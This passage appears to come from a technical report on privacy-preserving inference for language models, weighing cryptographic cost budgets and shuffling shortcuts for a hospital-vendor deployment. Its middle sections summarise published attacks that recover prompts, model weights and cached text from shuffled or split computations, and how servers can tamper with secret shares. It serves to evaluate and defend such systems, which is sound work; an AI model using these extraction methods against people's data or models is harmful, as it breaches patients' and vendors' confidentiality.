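The SIGMA projections have the best support. Das and colleagues fitted a curve to SIGMA's three smaller models and predicted the resource use of its 13-billion-weight model to within 8%. For PUMA and BumbleBee, they had one large model each and had to assume how resource use grows with model size. They appear to have made different assumptions about data traffic, because PUMA's projected traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights and BumbleBee's grows only with the square root. If PUMA's traffic also grew with the square root, its projection for 70 billion weights would be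 6.5 GB instead of 21 GB. The audit treats the projections as order-of-magnitude estimates, and says private inference with 70 billion weights takes 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary inference.

### Keys, bandwidth and batches

Das and colleagues identify three obstacles to running larger models, and each affects some systems more than others.

SIGMA's obstacle is its offline keys, which take much longer to send than the online phase takes to run. At 70 billion weights, one run would use up 1.4 TB of keys. Sending them at 9.4 Gbit/s would take about 20 minutes, while the online phase would take less than two. At the hospital's size, a 23-second run needs 255 GB of keys, which take 3.6 minutes to send at the same speed.

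Bandwidth limits every system whose servers exchange a lot of data. For a model with 70 billion weights, the projected traffic is 18 to 58 GB per token. Sending that over a 100 Mbit/s line would take 24 to 77 minutes, even if computation and communication rounds added no delay.

NEXUS sends little data but is efficient only when it processes queries in batches. Homomorphic encryption packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted value and processes them all at once, so a single query leaves much of the space empty. A batch of 32 queries takes about 28 minutes per token, an average of 52 seconds per query, but a single query also takes about 28 minutes. The average is a fair figure for a hospital that checks yesterday's notes overnight, but not for a doctor waiting for an answer about one patient.

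### The hospital's budget for a written answer

Suppose the hospital wants a 100-token written explanation for each note. PUMA is the natural system to start with because it ran a model of the right size and its figures cover the whole run. It needs three computing parties, and Dong and colleagues point out that these can be the model owner, the client and an outside organisation. The university computing centre would therefore become a third server instead of a dealer, with the same risk of collusion.

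Dong and colleagues published three measurements from running LLaMA-7B on three machines, each with 128 processor threads, connected with a round-trip time of 0.1 ms.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122.0 s | 0.907 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 200.5 s | 1.794 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 364.5 s | 3.857 GB |

The second output token therefore added 164 seconds and 2.1 GB. At that rate, 100 tokens take 16,400 seconds (about 4.6 hours) and 210 GB, so the servers could finish five notes a day.

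This estimate leaves out processing the note itself. Increasing the input from four tokens to eight added about 20 seconds and 0.22 GB per extra token, so at that rate a 100-token note would need roughly half an hour and 22 GB before the first word of the answer appears.

The real time and traffic are probably higher still. When PUMA produced its second output token, the text was nine tokens long, and nine tokens at 0.22 to 0.23 GB each add up to almost exactly the 2.1 GB measured. This suggests that the servers processed the whole text again instead of reusing cached keys and values. If so, each new token would require 22 GB of traffic at the start of the hospital's answer and 45 GB at the end. The whole answer would take about three days and 3.3 TB, so 4.6 hours and 210 GB would be a minimum. With a working cache, each new token might need little more than 0.23 GB.

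Distance between the servers would add further delay. Dong and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, but if PUMA needed as many per layer as estimated for FuseFSS, its 32 layers would take about 4,000 round trips per token. These would take 0.4 seconds at 0.1 ms each and more than five minutes at 80 ms. On a 100 Mbit/s line with 80 ms round trips, 100 tokens would take about 18 hours even at the optimistic rate. The hospital would do better to put its server in the same data centre as the vendor's, in a locked cabinet that only its own staff can open.

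### Where "five minutes per token" comes from

PUMA's title refers to LLaMA-7B "in five minutes", and later papers cite this as its speed. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review from November, gives about five minutes per generated token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) converts the same figure into 0.0033 tokens per second.

PUMA reports 200 seconds for the first token after an eight-token input and another 164 seconds for the second. None of its published measurements is five minutes for one token. Five minutes is a loose upper bound for very short inputs, and using it as a rate would raise the estimate for generating 100 tokens from 4.6 hours to 8.3. With a 100-token note as input, five minutes is too low, since the first token alone would take about half an hour.

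### One-word answers and small classifiers

If the hospital only wants "yes" or "no", one pass through the model is enough. SIGMA's online phase takes about 23 seconds for a model of this size, and Rajore and colleagues' private test of Llama2-7B took 12.3 seconds per sample. At SIGMA's speed, processing 200 notes a day would take 77 minutes. It would also use up 51 TB of keys, which would take 12 hours to send over a 9.4 Gbit/s line, so the service is possible only with a very fast connection to the dealer.

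The vendor could instead train a classifier the size of BERT-base to recognise drug reactions. The following budget is for 200 notes of 128 tokens each.

| System | Time per note | Time for 200 notes | Traffic for 200 notes | Keys for 200 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS, 1 GB/s network | 3.4 s | 11 min | 0.18 TB | 2.7 TB |
| PUMA, 5 Gbit/s network | 34 s | 1.9 h | 2.2 TB | none |
| EncFormer, 1 Gbit/s network | 2.1 min | 7 h | about 0.5 TB | none from a dealer |
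| EncFormer, 100 Mbit/s and 80 ms | 8.9 min | 30 h | about 0.5 TB | none from a dealer |

All but the last could finish overnight. EncFormer takes longer but needs no third organisation, so it suits a vendor and hospital that can't agree on a dealer. An ordinary GPU runs BERT-base in 4.5 milliseconds, about 28,000 times as fast as EncFormer on the local network. A hospital can tolerate a slowdown that large when the ordinary run takes only a few milliseconds.

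Time and traffic grow faster than the length of a note, because the model compares every token with every other. With FuseFSS, going from 128 tokens to 512 raised the time from 1.1 to 5.3 seconds and the traffic from 0.9 to 6.3 GB. The hospital should therefore remove boilerplate from its notes before sending them. These budgets are for semi-honest parties, and checks against cheating add to them.

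### The cost of homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital doesn't need to run a server, but the vendor's machine must do all the work on very large encrypted values. With the settings Garimella and colleagues call typical, one encrypted value holds up to 32,768 numbers and takes up about 25 MB, nearly a hundred times as much as the same numbers at 8 bytes each. They found that the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory, doing only about one operation for every ten bytes it fetches.

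Shifting the numbers within an encrypted value, which matrix products require, is also slow. For one feed-forward matrix of Llama 3, a simple method needs 24,579 shifts, while a better arrangement of the data needs only 272. Each multiplication also uses up part of the value's capacity for further computation, which the server has to restore by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. In EncFormer's comparison with THOR, a system that uses only homomorphic encryption, bootstrapping took 54% of THOR's time. EncFormer avoided bootstrapping by using MPC for the non-linear steps, and ran 3.5 times as fast as THOR on a local network, but only 2.9 times as fast on the slowest connection.

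*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a system outside the audit, speeds up the non-linear steps while keeping everything encrypted. For softmax, it computes the exponentials together under one encryption scheme and looks up the single reciprocal in a table under another, which takes half as long as using the first scheme for both.

For LLaMA-3-8B, ROSETTA takes 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on one A100 GPU, depending on the length of the text, and 2.3 to 2.5 hours per token on an ordinary processor. A 100-token answer would therefore take at least 8.6 hours on the GPU, not counting the time to process the note. That is almost twice PUMA's minimum. ROSETTA is much faster per token than NEXUS, which takes 28 minutes per token for a single query on four such GPUs, according to the audit. Because ROSETTA keeps the text's keys and values from one token to the next, it may well be faster than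 PUMA on longer notes.

Yu and colleagues' tests also cast doubt on NEXUS's place in the cost table. When they used its non-linear functions in LLaMA-3-8B, the predictions became useless, because NEXUS is designed for scores up to a fixed maximum, which a large model's scores exceed. ROSETTA raised the same model's perplexity by only 1.6%.

### Figures that mislead

A low headline time often covers only the online phase. In the audit, 11 of the 62 systems report online overhead alone and nine count other parts of the overhead. The vendor should ask how large the offline material is, who produces it and how many queries it lasts for. If it lasts for only one query, the time estimate should include delivering it.

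Some reported times are averages over a batch, which is easy to miss. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT on a GPU, averaged over 256 inputs. The whole batch takes about ten hours, so a hospital with one urgent note can't expect an answer in 2.36 minutes.

Public weights also make a system look faster. FuseFSS treats weights as public by default, so its figures above may be too low for the vendor, whose system must also perform multiplications with secret weights.

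Some systems are fast because they run an altered version of the model. EncFormer replaces softmax with a fifth power divided by a fixed constant, and uses a similar shortcut for layer normalisation. This requires retraining the model for each task. In EncFormer's tests, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.8% on judging film reviews and from 72.6% to 70.0% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The vendor should ask either how long inference takes with its model's original functions or how accurate the altered model is on drug reactions.

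Papers also use the same network label for different speeds. Ma and colleagues' "WAN", or long-distance network, carries 400 megabytes per second, while one of EncFormer's WANs carries 400 megabits per second, an eighth as much. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) uses 100 megabits per second and a 40 ms round trip. Many reported times are also calculated. EncFormer's designers measured computation on one GPU and added network delays by formula, and Yu and colleagues added up the times of separate modules.

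Figures can also change when one paper quotes another. The audit lists BumbleBee at 832 seconds (nearly 14 minutes) per token for a model of about 7 billion weights, while *Trusted Model Environment* lists about 8 minutes for LLaMA-7B. Before signing a contract, the vendor and the hospital should time a full-length invented note on their own machines and network connection, using fresh offline material and running nothing else in the batch.

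## Revealing shuffled intermediate values to save time

A 100-token answer would take the hospital at least 4.6 hours with PUMA, largely because of non-linear steps such as softmax and GELU, which an ordinary processor finishes almost instantly. Several research groups have therefore proposed letting one party see the actual numbers at each of these steps, shuffled into an order it doesn't know.

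*PermLLM* (2024) reports three seconds per token over a long-distance connection for ChatGLM-6B, a language model almost as large as the hospital's. This is much faster than PUMA, which took 164 seconds per token on a much faster network. At PermLLM's speed, the hospital would have its answer in five minutes.

### How the shortcut works

Suppose that a token's numbers before GELU are 2, −1, 0.5 and 3, and that the servers hold them as secret shares. The protocol shuffles the shares in a secret order and reveals the shuffled numbers to one party, which sees 0.5, 2, 3 and −1. That party computes GELU of each number and splits the results into new shares, and the protocol restores the original order. GELU treats every number separately, so the shuffle doesn't affect the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*,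 report that each step takes two rounds of messages, however complicated the function, and that the overall speedup is tens of times.

Softmax and layer normalisation combine all the numbers in a row, so the protocol has to keep each row together. PermLLM shuffles the numbers within each row and then shuffles the rows. For GELU, it can shuffle the whole table at once.

STIP, another 2024 design, uses almost no cryptography. The vendor shuffles the rows and columns of its weight matrices and gives the shuffled model to an outside server. The vendor also tells the user the matching order, which the user applies to each token's numbers before sending them. The server then runs the model in ordinary arithmetic, and the shuffles cancel out. Centaur builds on STIP by keeping most of the attention step in secret shares, but it still reveals shuffled values at the non-linear steps.

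The papers on all three systems argued that nobody could try every order. Four numbers have only 24 possible orders, but 4,096 numbers, the width of LLaMA-7B, have more than 10^13,000. PermLLM called the loss of privacy "negligible" but acknowledged that its security assumption about the shuffle was non-standard.

### Recovering the notes

An attacker can recover the notes without finding the order. Suppose the word "warfarin" produces the numbers 3, 8 and 1 at some layer, and "aspirin" produces 3, 7 and 1. A server that sees 8, 1 and 3 can sort them, compare them with each word's sorted numbers, and find that the word was "warfarin".

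Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, turned this into a way of reading whole prompts. Their attacker knows the model and sees its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at some layer. In the simplest case, without shuffling, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model up to that layer and keeps the one whose numbers match the first hidden state.
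2. With the first token fixed, the attacker tries every possible second token and compares the results with the second hidden state.
3. The attacker continues in the same way to the end of the prompt.

This works because each token's hidden state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 100-token note takes at most 3.2 million trials instead of 32,000^100. Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to try likely tokens first, which reduced the average to about 100 trials per token. Recovering a 50-token prompt then took about two minutes instead of many hours.

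If the rows are shuffled too, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining rows. Only one row can belong to the first token, because every other row also depends on earlier tokens. Once the attacker has found that row, only one fits as the second, and continuing this way recovers both the text and the order of the rows.

Numerical results vary slightly between machines, so the attack accepts a close match instead of an exact one. It still rarely confused similar tokens. Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six layers of each of two models. Against PermLLM's double shuffle, they recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts in full from Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They tested the attack on hidden states they had shuffled themselves, without running the three private systems.

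In the hospital's arrangement, the vendor knows the weights, so it could use this attack to read the notes if its server A performs the non-linear steps.

An outside STIP server doesn't know the original weights, but it can test candidates just as well with its shuffled copy. The server lacks the table that turns tokens into numbers, but in many language models this table is the same matrix as the final layer, which the server has in shuffled form. In other models, the server can collect the numbers for common tokens from the requests it receives.

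### Recovering the weights

The vendor could let the hospital's server B perform the non-linear steps instead. B doesn't know the weights, so it can't test candidate tokens, and the hospital already knows its own notes. But B would see the inputs and outputs of each matrix product, and could use them to work out the weights.

Without shuffling, an attacker who knows the inputs and sees the outputs can solve for the weights with simple algebra. If inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and inputs of 1 and 3 give 11, the two weights must be 2 and 3. Recovering a matrix with thousands of inputs takes thousands of such examples. Shuffling is supposed to prevent this by hiding which number in one example corresponds to which number in the next.

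Li and colleagues found a way to match up the shuffled values from different runs. Their attacker submits the same prompt repeatedly. The protocol uses a new order each time, but the numbers hardly change. If one run gives 2.05, 0.31 and −1.20, and the next gives −1.2001, 2.0502 and 0.3099, the attacker can easily pair them. The tiny differences come from the random rounding in truncation, described earlier. The attack depends on them, because if every run gave identical numbers, the attacker would have only one equation, however often they repeated the prompt.

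The attacker never learns the original order, so the recovered matrices have their rows and columns rearranged. As long as neighbouring layers use the same arrangement, the copy computes the same function as the original. A STIP server therefore has a nearly complete working copy from the start, missing only the parts that convert between words and numbers.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. With 18 fractional bits, they correctly matched 3,070 of 3,072 numbers in GPT-2's widest layer. Nearly identical runs make the equations sensitive to small errors, so they used about 49,000 queries for GPT-2, 16 times as many as that layer has inputs, and about 33,000 for Pythia-70m.

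The stolen models were poor at first, but a few minutes of further training almost closed the gap in perplexity.

| Version of the model | Perplexity, Pythia-70m | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after at most 6 minutes of training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

These figures come from a single collection of texts, so the copies might do worse on other tasks.

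Li and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar per model, but they use the prices of an ordinary online service with one-word answers. Private inference would cost much more. By the same rule, a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions would need about 176,000 queries. These would take about six days at three seconds each, or more than two years for a hospital limited to 200 notes a day. The recovered weights also become less accurate as models grow, and the hospital's model has more than 50 times as many weights as GPT-2.

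A query limit would therefore slow this attack considerably. But the vendor couldn't spot the attack from the prompts, because it isn't allowed to see that they are all the same.

### Recovering a summary of each layer

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, recover less than a working copy of the model, but what they recover is exact and takes far fewer queries. They attack SAFHIRE, a system in which the server multiplies encrypted inputs by its weights and shuffles the results. The client decrypts the results, applies ReLU, and encrypts them again for the next layer.

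The client can feed any numbers into a layer. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, and its weights are 3, −1 and 4 for the first input and 0, 2 and 5 for the second. If the client sends 1 and 0, the server returns the first column of weights in some order, perhaps 4, 3, −1. Sending 0 and 1 gives the second column. Sending only zeros gives the constants that the layer adds to its results, if it has any. A layer with *d* inputs therefore takes *d* + 1 queries.

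The attacker now knows which numbers are in each column, but not which output each number belongs to, so they can't run the layer. If the layer adds constants, the attacker sees each weight with a constant added and generally can't separate the two. From the second layer on, SAFHIRE also hides which column belongs to which input.

Kim and Lee recovered this information without error for all 21 layers of a small image-recognition network, using 5,712 queries. Using a new shuffle for every query made no difference. In simulations, the method also worked without error on eight larger image networks and a vision transformer.

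Such a summary is still useful to an attacker. Kim and Lee used it to tell apart all 190 pairs among 20 separately trained copies of one network. They also matched 15 fine-tuned networks to the models they came from. A competitor could use the same method to find out whether the vendor built its product on a particular open model.

The summary also improved, by up to 3.1 percentage points, an imitation model trained on the network's answers. But most of this gain didn't depend on having the right network's summary, since a summary from a different network helped almost as much.

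### Why counting the orders is misleading

None of these attackers has to guess the order of the shuffled values, so the number of possible orders doesn't show how hard their attacks are. Sorting the values gives the same list whatever order they were in, and that list depends on the secret. A shuffle protects a secret only if other possible secrets would have produced the same collection of values.

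STIP and Centaur also rely on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of data are related. The theorem implies that multiplying a token's numbers by a random matrix and shuffling the result leaves them, on average, less correlated with the originals than a single random weighted sum of the originals would be. Both papers assume that nobody could reconstruct the token from one such sum.

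Thomas and colleagues object that one number may be enough to identify a token, because the attacker only has to choose among the tokens in the vocabulary and each may give a different sum. They haven't tested this, but they prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another and still be easier to reconstruct from each other. The theorem they object to also treats each token separately, whereas their attack uses how each token depends on the earlier ones.

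SAFHIRE cites differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about which of two similar inputs produced it. Kim and Lee point out that this compares two inputs to the same model, while the vendor needs to prevent people from telling two models apart. The argument also relies on the encryption's small random errors to blur the results. But these errors must be less than half the distance between neighbouring values for the client to decrypt correctly, so the attacker can remove them by rounding.

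The three attacks have different requirements.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it recovers | Where it is untested or doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | The weights, or a shuffled copy that runs; one layer's values for the whole prompt | The prompt | Models such as BERT, where tokens also depend on later ones; values shuffled across all tokens at once |
| Li and colleagues | The architecture; many runs of a chosen prompt, with shuffled values from every layer | A working copy of the weights | Models larger than GPT-2 |
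| Kim and Lee | The spacing between possible values; freedom to feed any numbers into a layer | The sorted contents of each column | STIP and Centaur; systems that check the client's inputs |

Shuffling values across all tokens doesn't make PermLLM secure, because PermLLM can do this only for GELU and still reveals whole rows at softmax and layer normalisation.

Kim and Lee also exclude PermLLM from their result because, they say, it shuffles only the order of the tokens. This reason is doubtful, since Thomas and colleagues describe PermLLM as also shuffling the numbers within each token. A better reason may be that a user who can submit only text can't give a layer an input that is all zeros except for a single 1.

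### Adding noise

If the attacks depend on recognising numbers, the obvious defence is to change the numbers slightly. Thomas and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2. They used ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, to measure how much of the prompt the attack still recovered. They also gave the model a general test of language, reasoning and mathematics.

| Change to the model | Recovery without a shuffle | Recovery with PermLLM's shuffle | Test score compared with the original |
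|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of size 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of size 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random extra token at the start | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Scores slightly above 100% are within the test's normal variation. In the second row, a little noise combined with a shuffle stopped the attack without harming the model. A vendor shouldn't rely on the 0.07, though, because Thomas and colleagues warned that an improved attack might still succeed. In the abstract of the conference version, they state more broadly that their attack remains effective against "various permutation and noise-based defenses".

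Adding noise did not adequately protect SAFHIRE. Kim and Lee could still identify all 20 networks with noise at 100 times the level at which decryption is reliable. At 1,000 times, identification failed, but one network's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 59.0%. An attacker can also reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results. At that noise level, five repetitions cut the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

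### Dividing the tokens between servers

The conference version of *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different defence called Cascade. It divides the tokens among several servers, so no server has the hidden states for the whole prompt.

This interrupts the token-by-token search. Suppose a server sees the first two tokens of a note and then the seventh. To test a candidate for the seventh, it also has to guess the four in between. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10^22 combinations of those five tokens. A language model could rule out most of them, so the protection depends on how predictable the text is and how large the gaps are.

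Thomas and colleagues found Cascade secure against their own attack and earlier ones, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that the servers learn nothing. Cascade also requires that the servers not pool their tokens. It is meant to protect the user's input when the weights are public, so it wouldn't keep a vendor's weights secret.

### Running the first layers at the hospital

In split inference, the hospital runs the first few layers on its own computer and sends only the resulting numbers to the vendor, which runs the rest. Neither side computes on encrypted data, so this is about as fast as ordinary inference. The vendor has to give the hospital the first layers but keeps most of its weights to itself.

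But the vendor knows those first layers too and can work backwards through them. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with random numbers in place of the tokens and gradually adjust them until the first layers produce the values the server received. They then replace each set of numbers with the nearest real token. Unlike Thomas and colleagues, they recover all the tokens together.

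One of their tests, which is close to the hospital's case, uses dialogues between doctors and patients that average 112 tokens. The client runs the first five blocks of layers. With Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the attack recovered 99.3% of the tokens. On a set of general questions, it took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical text is easier to recover because specialist terms have few close neighbours among the tokens. If so, drug names would be among the easiest words to identify in the hospital's notes.

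Keeping more blocks on the client's side helps only a little. In a test on the smallest Qwen3 model, where the client also set half of the numbers to zero before sending them, an attacker recovered 99.6% of the tokens when the client kept two blocks and 75.8% when it kept seven. Adding random noise either left most of the text readable or ruined the model's answers.

Fan and colleagues' own defence, PriPert, removes numbers so as to make working backwards as hard as possible. On the medical dialogues, the attack recovered 17.9% of the tokens when the client used PriPert to remove 70% of the numbers, compared with 73.3% when the client removed the smallest ones instead. With another small model, Falcon3-1B, the attack still recovered 31.4% against PriPert. Fan and colleagues report only a small loss in answer quality, but a hospital could hardly accept that the vendor might read a fifth or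 a third of each note.

The same danger arises when several organisations each run some of a model's layers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how an attacker can reconstruct prompts from the values passed between these organisations, even with a limited number of queries and no extra data.

### Shuffled caches

Ordinary services often store a language model's cache of keys and values on other machines or share it between requests, which exposes the text to anyone who can read the cache. KV-Cloak, a recent defence, disguises the cache one block at a time, and a block might hold 16 tokens. It mixes the block's numbers using secret matrices, adds a marker to one row so that the service can undo the process, and shuffles the rows, which have about 21 trillion possible orders in a block of 16.

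*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker could reduce this to 16. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one word many times. All 16 rows of a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. Subtracting one disguised block from another cancels the repeated word and leaves only the effect of moving the marker. The attacker can work out the secret matrices from these differences.

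KV-Cloak picks a new order for each block but uses the same matrices for many requests. An attacker who recovers the matrices can therefore use them to read other people's blocks, by comparing each row with a table of what every token looks like in the public model. In 100 trials with different secrets, a prompt of 2,048 tokens was always enough to recover the matrices.

Yi and colleagues tested 3,000 real user prompts on eleven models and recovered every token in the complete blocks. They didn't recover the order of tokens within a block, so they had a language model guess it. The guesses put only 29% of tokens in the right place and got one prompt out of 602 entirely right. But even unordered tokens can reveal private details. In 100 invented requests containing a password, a medical record number or another private detail, the attack picked the right value from 100 candidates with an expected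 accuracy of 97.5%.

The attacker needs the public model, read access to the cache, and a prompt of their own processed with the same secrets as the victim's. When Yi and colleagues changed the secrets, recovery using the old secrets fell to 0.4%. They also found that repeated words reduce the number of possible row arrangements in PermLLM in the same way, though they did not develop a full attack on PermLLM.

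VeilKV, proposed as a replacement for KV-Cloak, encrypts the stored cache with standard methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 103 to 555 milliseconds per request, depending on the request's length, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. VeilKV protects the cache in storage, but the service still has to decrypt the cache before using it, so whoever controls that computation can read it.

### A test for schemes that open intermediate values

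The vendor and the hospital can check a proposed shortcut in five steps:

1. **List everything each party sees, then try to forge it.** This is the simulator test described earlier. A simulator can forge secret shares and freshly masked numbers, because they look random. It can't forge shuffled activations, because it doesn't know which numbers to shuffle. If a scheme passes for every party, the remaining steps are unnecessary.
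2. **Remove as much of the disguise as possible.** Sort the values, round them, and average them over repeated runs. If two different notes or two different models still give different results, an attacker may be able to tell them apart.
3. **Try the most awkward inputs the system accepts.** These include one word repeated many times, the same note submitted thousands of times and, if users can send numbers directly, a single 1 among zeros.
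4. **Give the attacker everything that party could really have.** The vendor knows the weights, and the hospital can choose its notes. An outside host can open an account as an ordinary customer and do the same.
5. **Measure secrecy and accuracy at the same setting.** Noise that stops an attack is useful only if the model can still recognise drug reactions.

PermLLM's approach fails the first step whether the vendor's server or the hospital's sees the shuffled values. A scheme that fails this step but passes the other four has only withstood the attacks its testers thought of. That may be acceptable for data that goes out of date in a month, but patient notes remain sensitive for decades. Anyone who records the shuffled values today can try a better attack on them later.

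## Checking the computation and the identity of the model

Secret sharing keeps the weights and the notes hidden, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. When the servers multiplied 7 by 5 earlier, server A got 22 and server B got 13, which add up to 35. If A's operator adds 10 and sends 32, the analyst gets 45. A share of 32 looks as random as a share of 22, so neither the analyst nor B notices the change.

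The answer can also be wrong when both servers follow the protocol. The vendor may have installed a smaller model than the hospital paid for, or the agreed model may be bad at recognising drug reactions. The hospital therefore needs separate checks of whether the servers followed the protocol, whether they used the agreed weights, and whether the agreed model performs well.

Researchers have paid little attention to whether customers get the model they contracted for. *From Models to Services* calls this "service integrity": the answers must have almost exactly the same distribution as the contracted model's, and the bill must follow the published prices. Of the 120 studies it classifies, 44.2% deal with how models behave, for instance under manipulation, while service integrity, availability and accountability together make up 13.3%.

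### Tags that expose a changed share

The standard defence against a changed share is a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. In SPDZ-family protocols, the tag of a value is the value multiplied by a secret key, and the servers hold the value, the key and the tag only as shares. The example below uses the modulus 101 because tags work best with a prime modulus.

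| | Server A's share | Server B's share | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 60 | 76 | 35 |
| Key | 44 | 74 | 17 |
| Tag (key × answer) | 71 | 19 | 90 |

Suppose server A adds 10 to its share of the answer, so the opened value is 45. Each server multiplies its share of the key by 45 and subtracts its share of the tag. A gets 91 and B gets 79, which add up to 69 modulo 101. With the correct answer, 35, they would get 55 and 46, which add up to 0 modulo 101. A nonzero total exposes the cheating, and the honest server stops the run.

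To avoid detection, A would also have to add 69 to its share of the tag, because 17 × 10 is 69 modulo 101. A doesn't know the key, so it has to guess, and has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a prime close to 2^64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion.

Each server also sends a commitment to its result before either reveals anything. Otherwise, if B announced its 79 first, A could claim to have got 22, and the total would be 0.

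The servers compute the tag of each result from the tags of its inputs. When they add two values, they also add the tags. In a multiplication with a Beaver triple, the product is a combination of *a*, *b* and *c* with publicly known multipliers, so the same combination of their tags gives the product's tag. The servers can leave all the checking until the end of a run, when they test one random combination of every value they have opened. They must do this before they open the answer, because an answer computed from tampered values can reveal a secret.

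### What tags cost

The hospital's servers compute modulo 2^64, where simple tags are weak. Modulo 100, for example, if A adds 50 to its share, the correct tag changes by 0 if the key is even and by 50 if it is odd, so A can guess the change correctly half the time. SPDZ2k, a variant for powers of two, avoids this by doing the arithmetic with extra bits. With 64 extra bits, the chance that a single false value goes undetected is at most 1 in 2^64.

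Each share then takes 16 bytes instead of 8, and its tag takes another 16. One server's share of the 7-billion-weight model grows from 56 GB to 224 GB, and a Beaver triple also becomes four times as large. Each opened value takes twice as much traffic. These figures cover only the multiplications, but comparisons and other non-linear steps also need protection. SHARK, a two-server system, protects these steps with function secret sharing keys that produce tagged results.

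Das and colleagues say that security against malicious parties requires substantial extra work. The vendor and the hospital would have to run their own trial to measure the slowdown for a 7-billion-weight model.

Even with tags, the servers need an honest dealer, because the dealer knows the key and can help either server forge an answer. A dealer acting alone can also hand out a false triple, for example with *c* = 21 instead of 20, which turns the product 35 into 36. The servers can detect the false triple by using up a second triple to test the first, with a random multiplier they choose after receiving both.

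### Cross-checks with three servers

With replicated shares, two servers hold each share. Server 1 lacks the third share of the weight, 25, but servers 2 and 3 both have it. If server 1 asks both for it and their replies differ, one of them has sent a false share. When only one server is corrupt, this check always catches a false share. To save traffic, one of the two can send a short hash of the share, a kind of checksum, instead of the share itself.

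The servers also have to check the multiplication itself. In the earlier example, server 1 computed its part of the product alone, masked it to get 59, and sent it to server 3. If server 1 instead sends 69 and keeps 69 for itself, the two copies agree, but the product is 45 instead of 35.

The servers can check a matrix product with little computation. Suppose they have computed *Z* = *WX* for a 100-token note, so *X* and *Z* have 100 columns each. After fixing *Z*, they choose 100 random multipliers and use them to combine the columns of *X* into one, then use the same multipliers to combine the columns of *Z*. Multiplying *W* by the combined column of *X* should give the combined column of *Z*. The servers still have to verify this smaller product by another method, such as a spare triple, but it has a hundredth of the multiplications. Working modulo a power of two again requires extra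 bits to make the chance of missing an error small.

Mosformer runs transformers on three servers and protects against one malicious server. It requires an honest majority, so two colluding servers can still forge any answer.

### How cheating reveals secrets

A party may depart from the protocol to learn the other party's secrets, without caring about the answer. The MUSE paper, which introduced the two-party system for malicious clients mentioned earlier, showed how such a client could steal a model when the protocol assumes semi-honest parties.

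Between layers, the client and the server each hold a share of every intermediate value, so a client that adds 1 to its share adds 1 to the value. Suppose the last layer multiplies one of its inputs by a secret weight of 3. If the client repeats a query and adds 1 to that input, the output rises by 3. Once the client has learned the last layer's weights this way, it can work backwards through the other layers.

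In the hospital's arrangement, an employee with access to server B is in this position. The employee would learn much less per query if the analyst received only "yes" or "no" instead of the model's full scores, but that would only slow the theft. MUSE puts tags on the client's shares so the server can detect any change, but it does not protect the hospital against a malicious vendor.

A cheater can also learn about the secret data from whether a run fails. In the GELU computation traced earlier, the servers multiply each candidate result by its secret selection bit. If server A corrupts a candidate whose bit is 0, the error disappears and the run finishes normally. If the bit is 1, the answer is wrong and a check at the end stops the run. A therefore learns whether the secret value lies on that candidate's part of the curve. To prevent this attack, called a selective abort, the tags have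 to cover every intermediate value, so that a corrupted candidate stops the run whatever its bit.

Even if the servers run no checks, the vendor can get the same signal from a phone call. If the hospital complains about a nonsensical answer, the vendor learns that its error mattered. Proof systems have a similar problem. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if numerical errors sometimes prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure reveals something about the hidden values. The hospital should treat a failed run as a security incident and investigate before anyone repeats it.

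### The Silver Platter attack

Homomorphic encryption has its own version of this problem. Sperling and Kulkarni give the name "Silver Platter" to the attack described earlier, in which an outside host returns the encrypted weights instead of the answer. Their defence relies on the fact that one encrypted value has room for many numbers:

1. The vendor places secret test inputs next to the analyst's data and shuffles everything.
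2. The host runs the model on the data and a random function of the same form on the tests, without knowing which places hold which.
3. The vendor and the analyst multiply every result by a random factor, still under encryption, and the analyst decrypts these disguised results.
4. The analyst sends the vendor a hash of the test results. The vendor knows what they should be and compares.
5. If they match, the vendor reveals the factors, and the analyst divides by them to get the answer.

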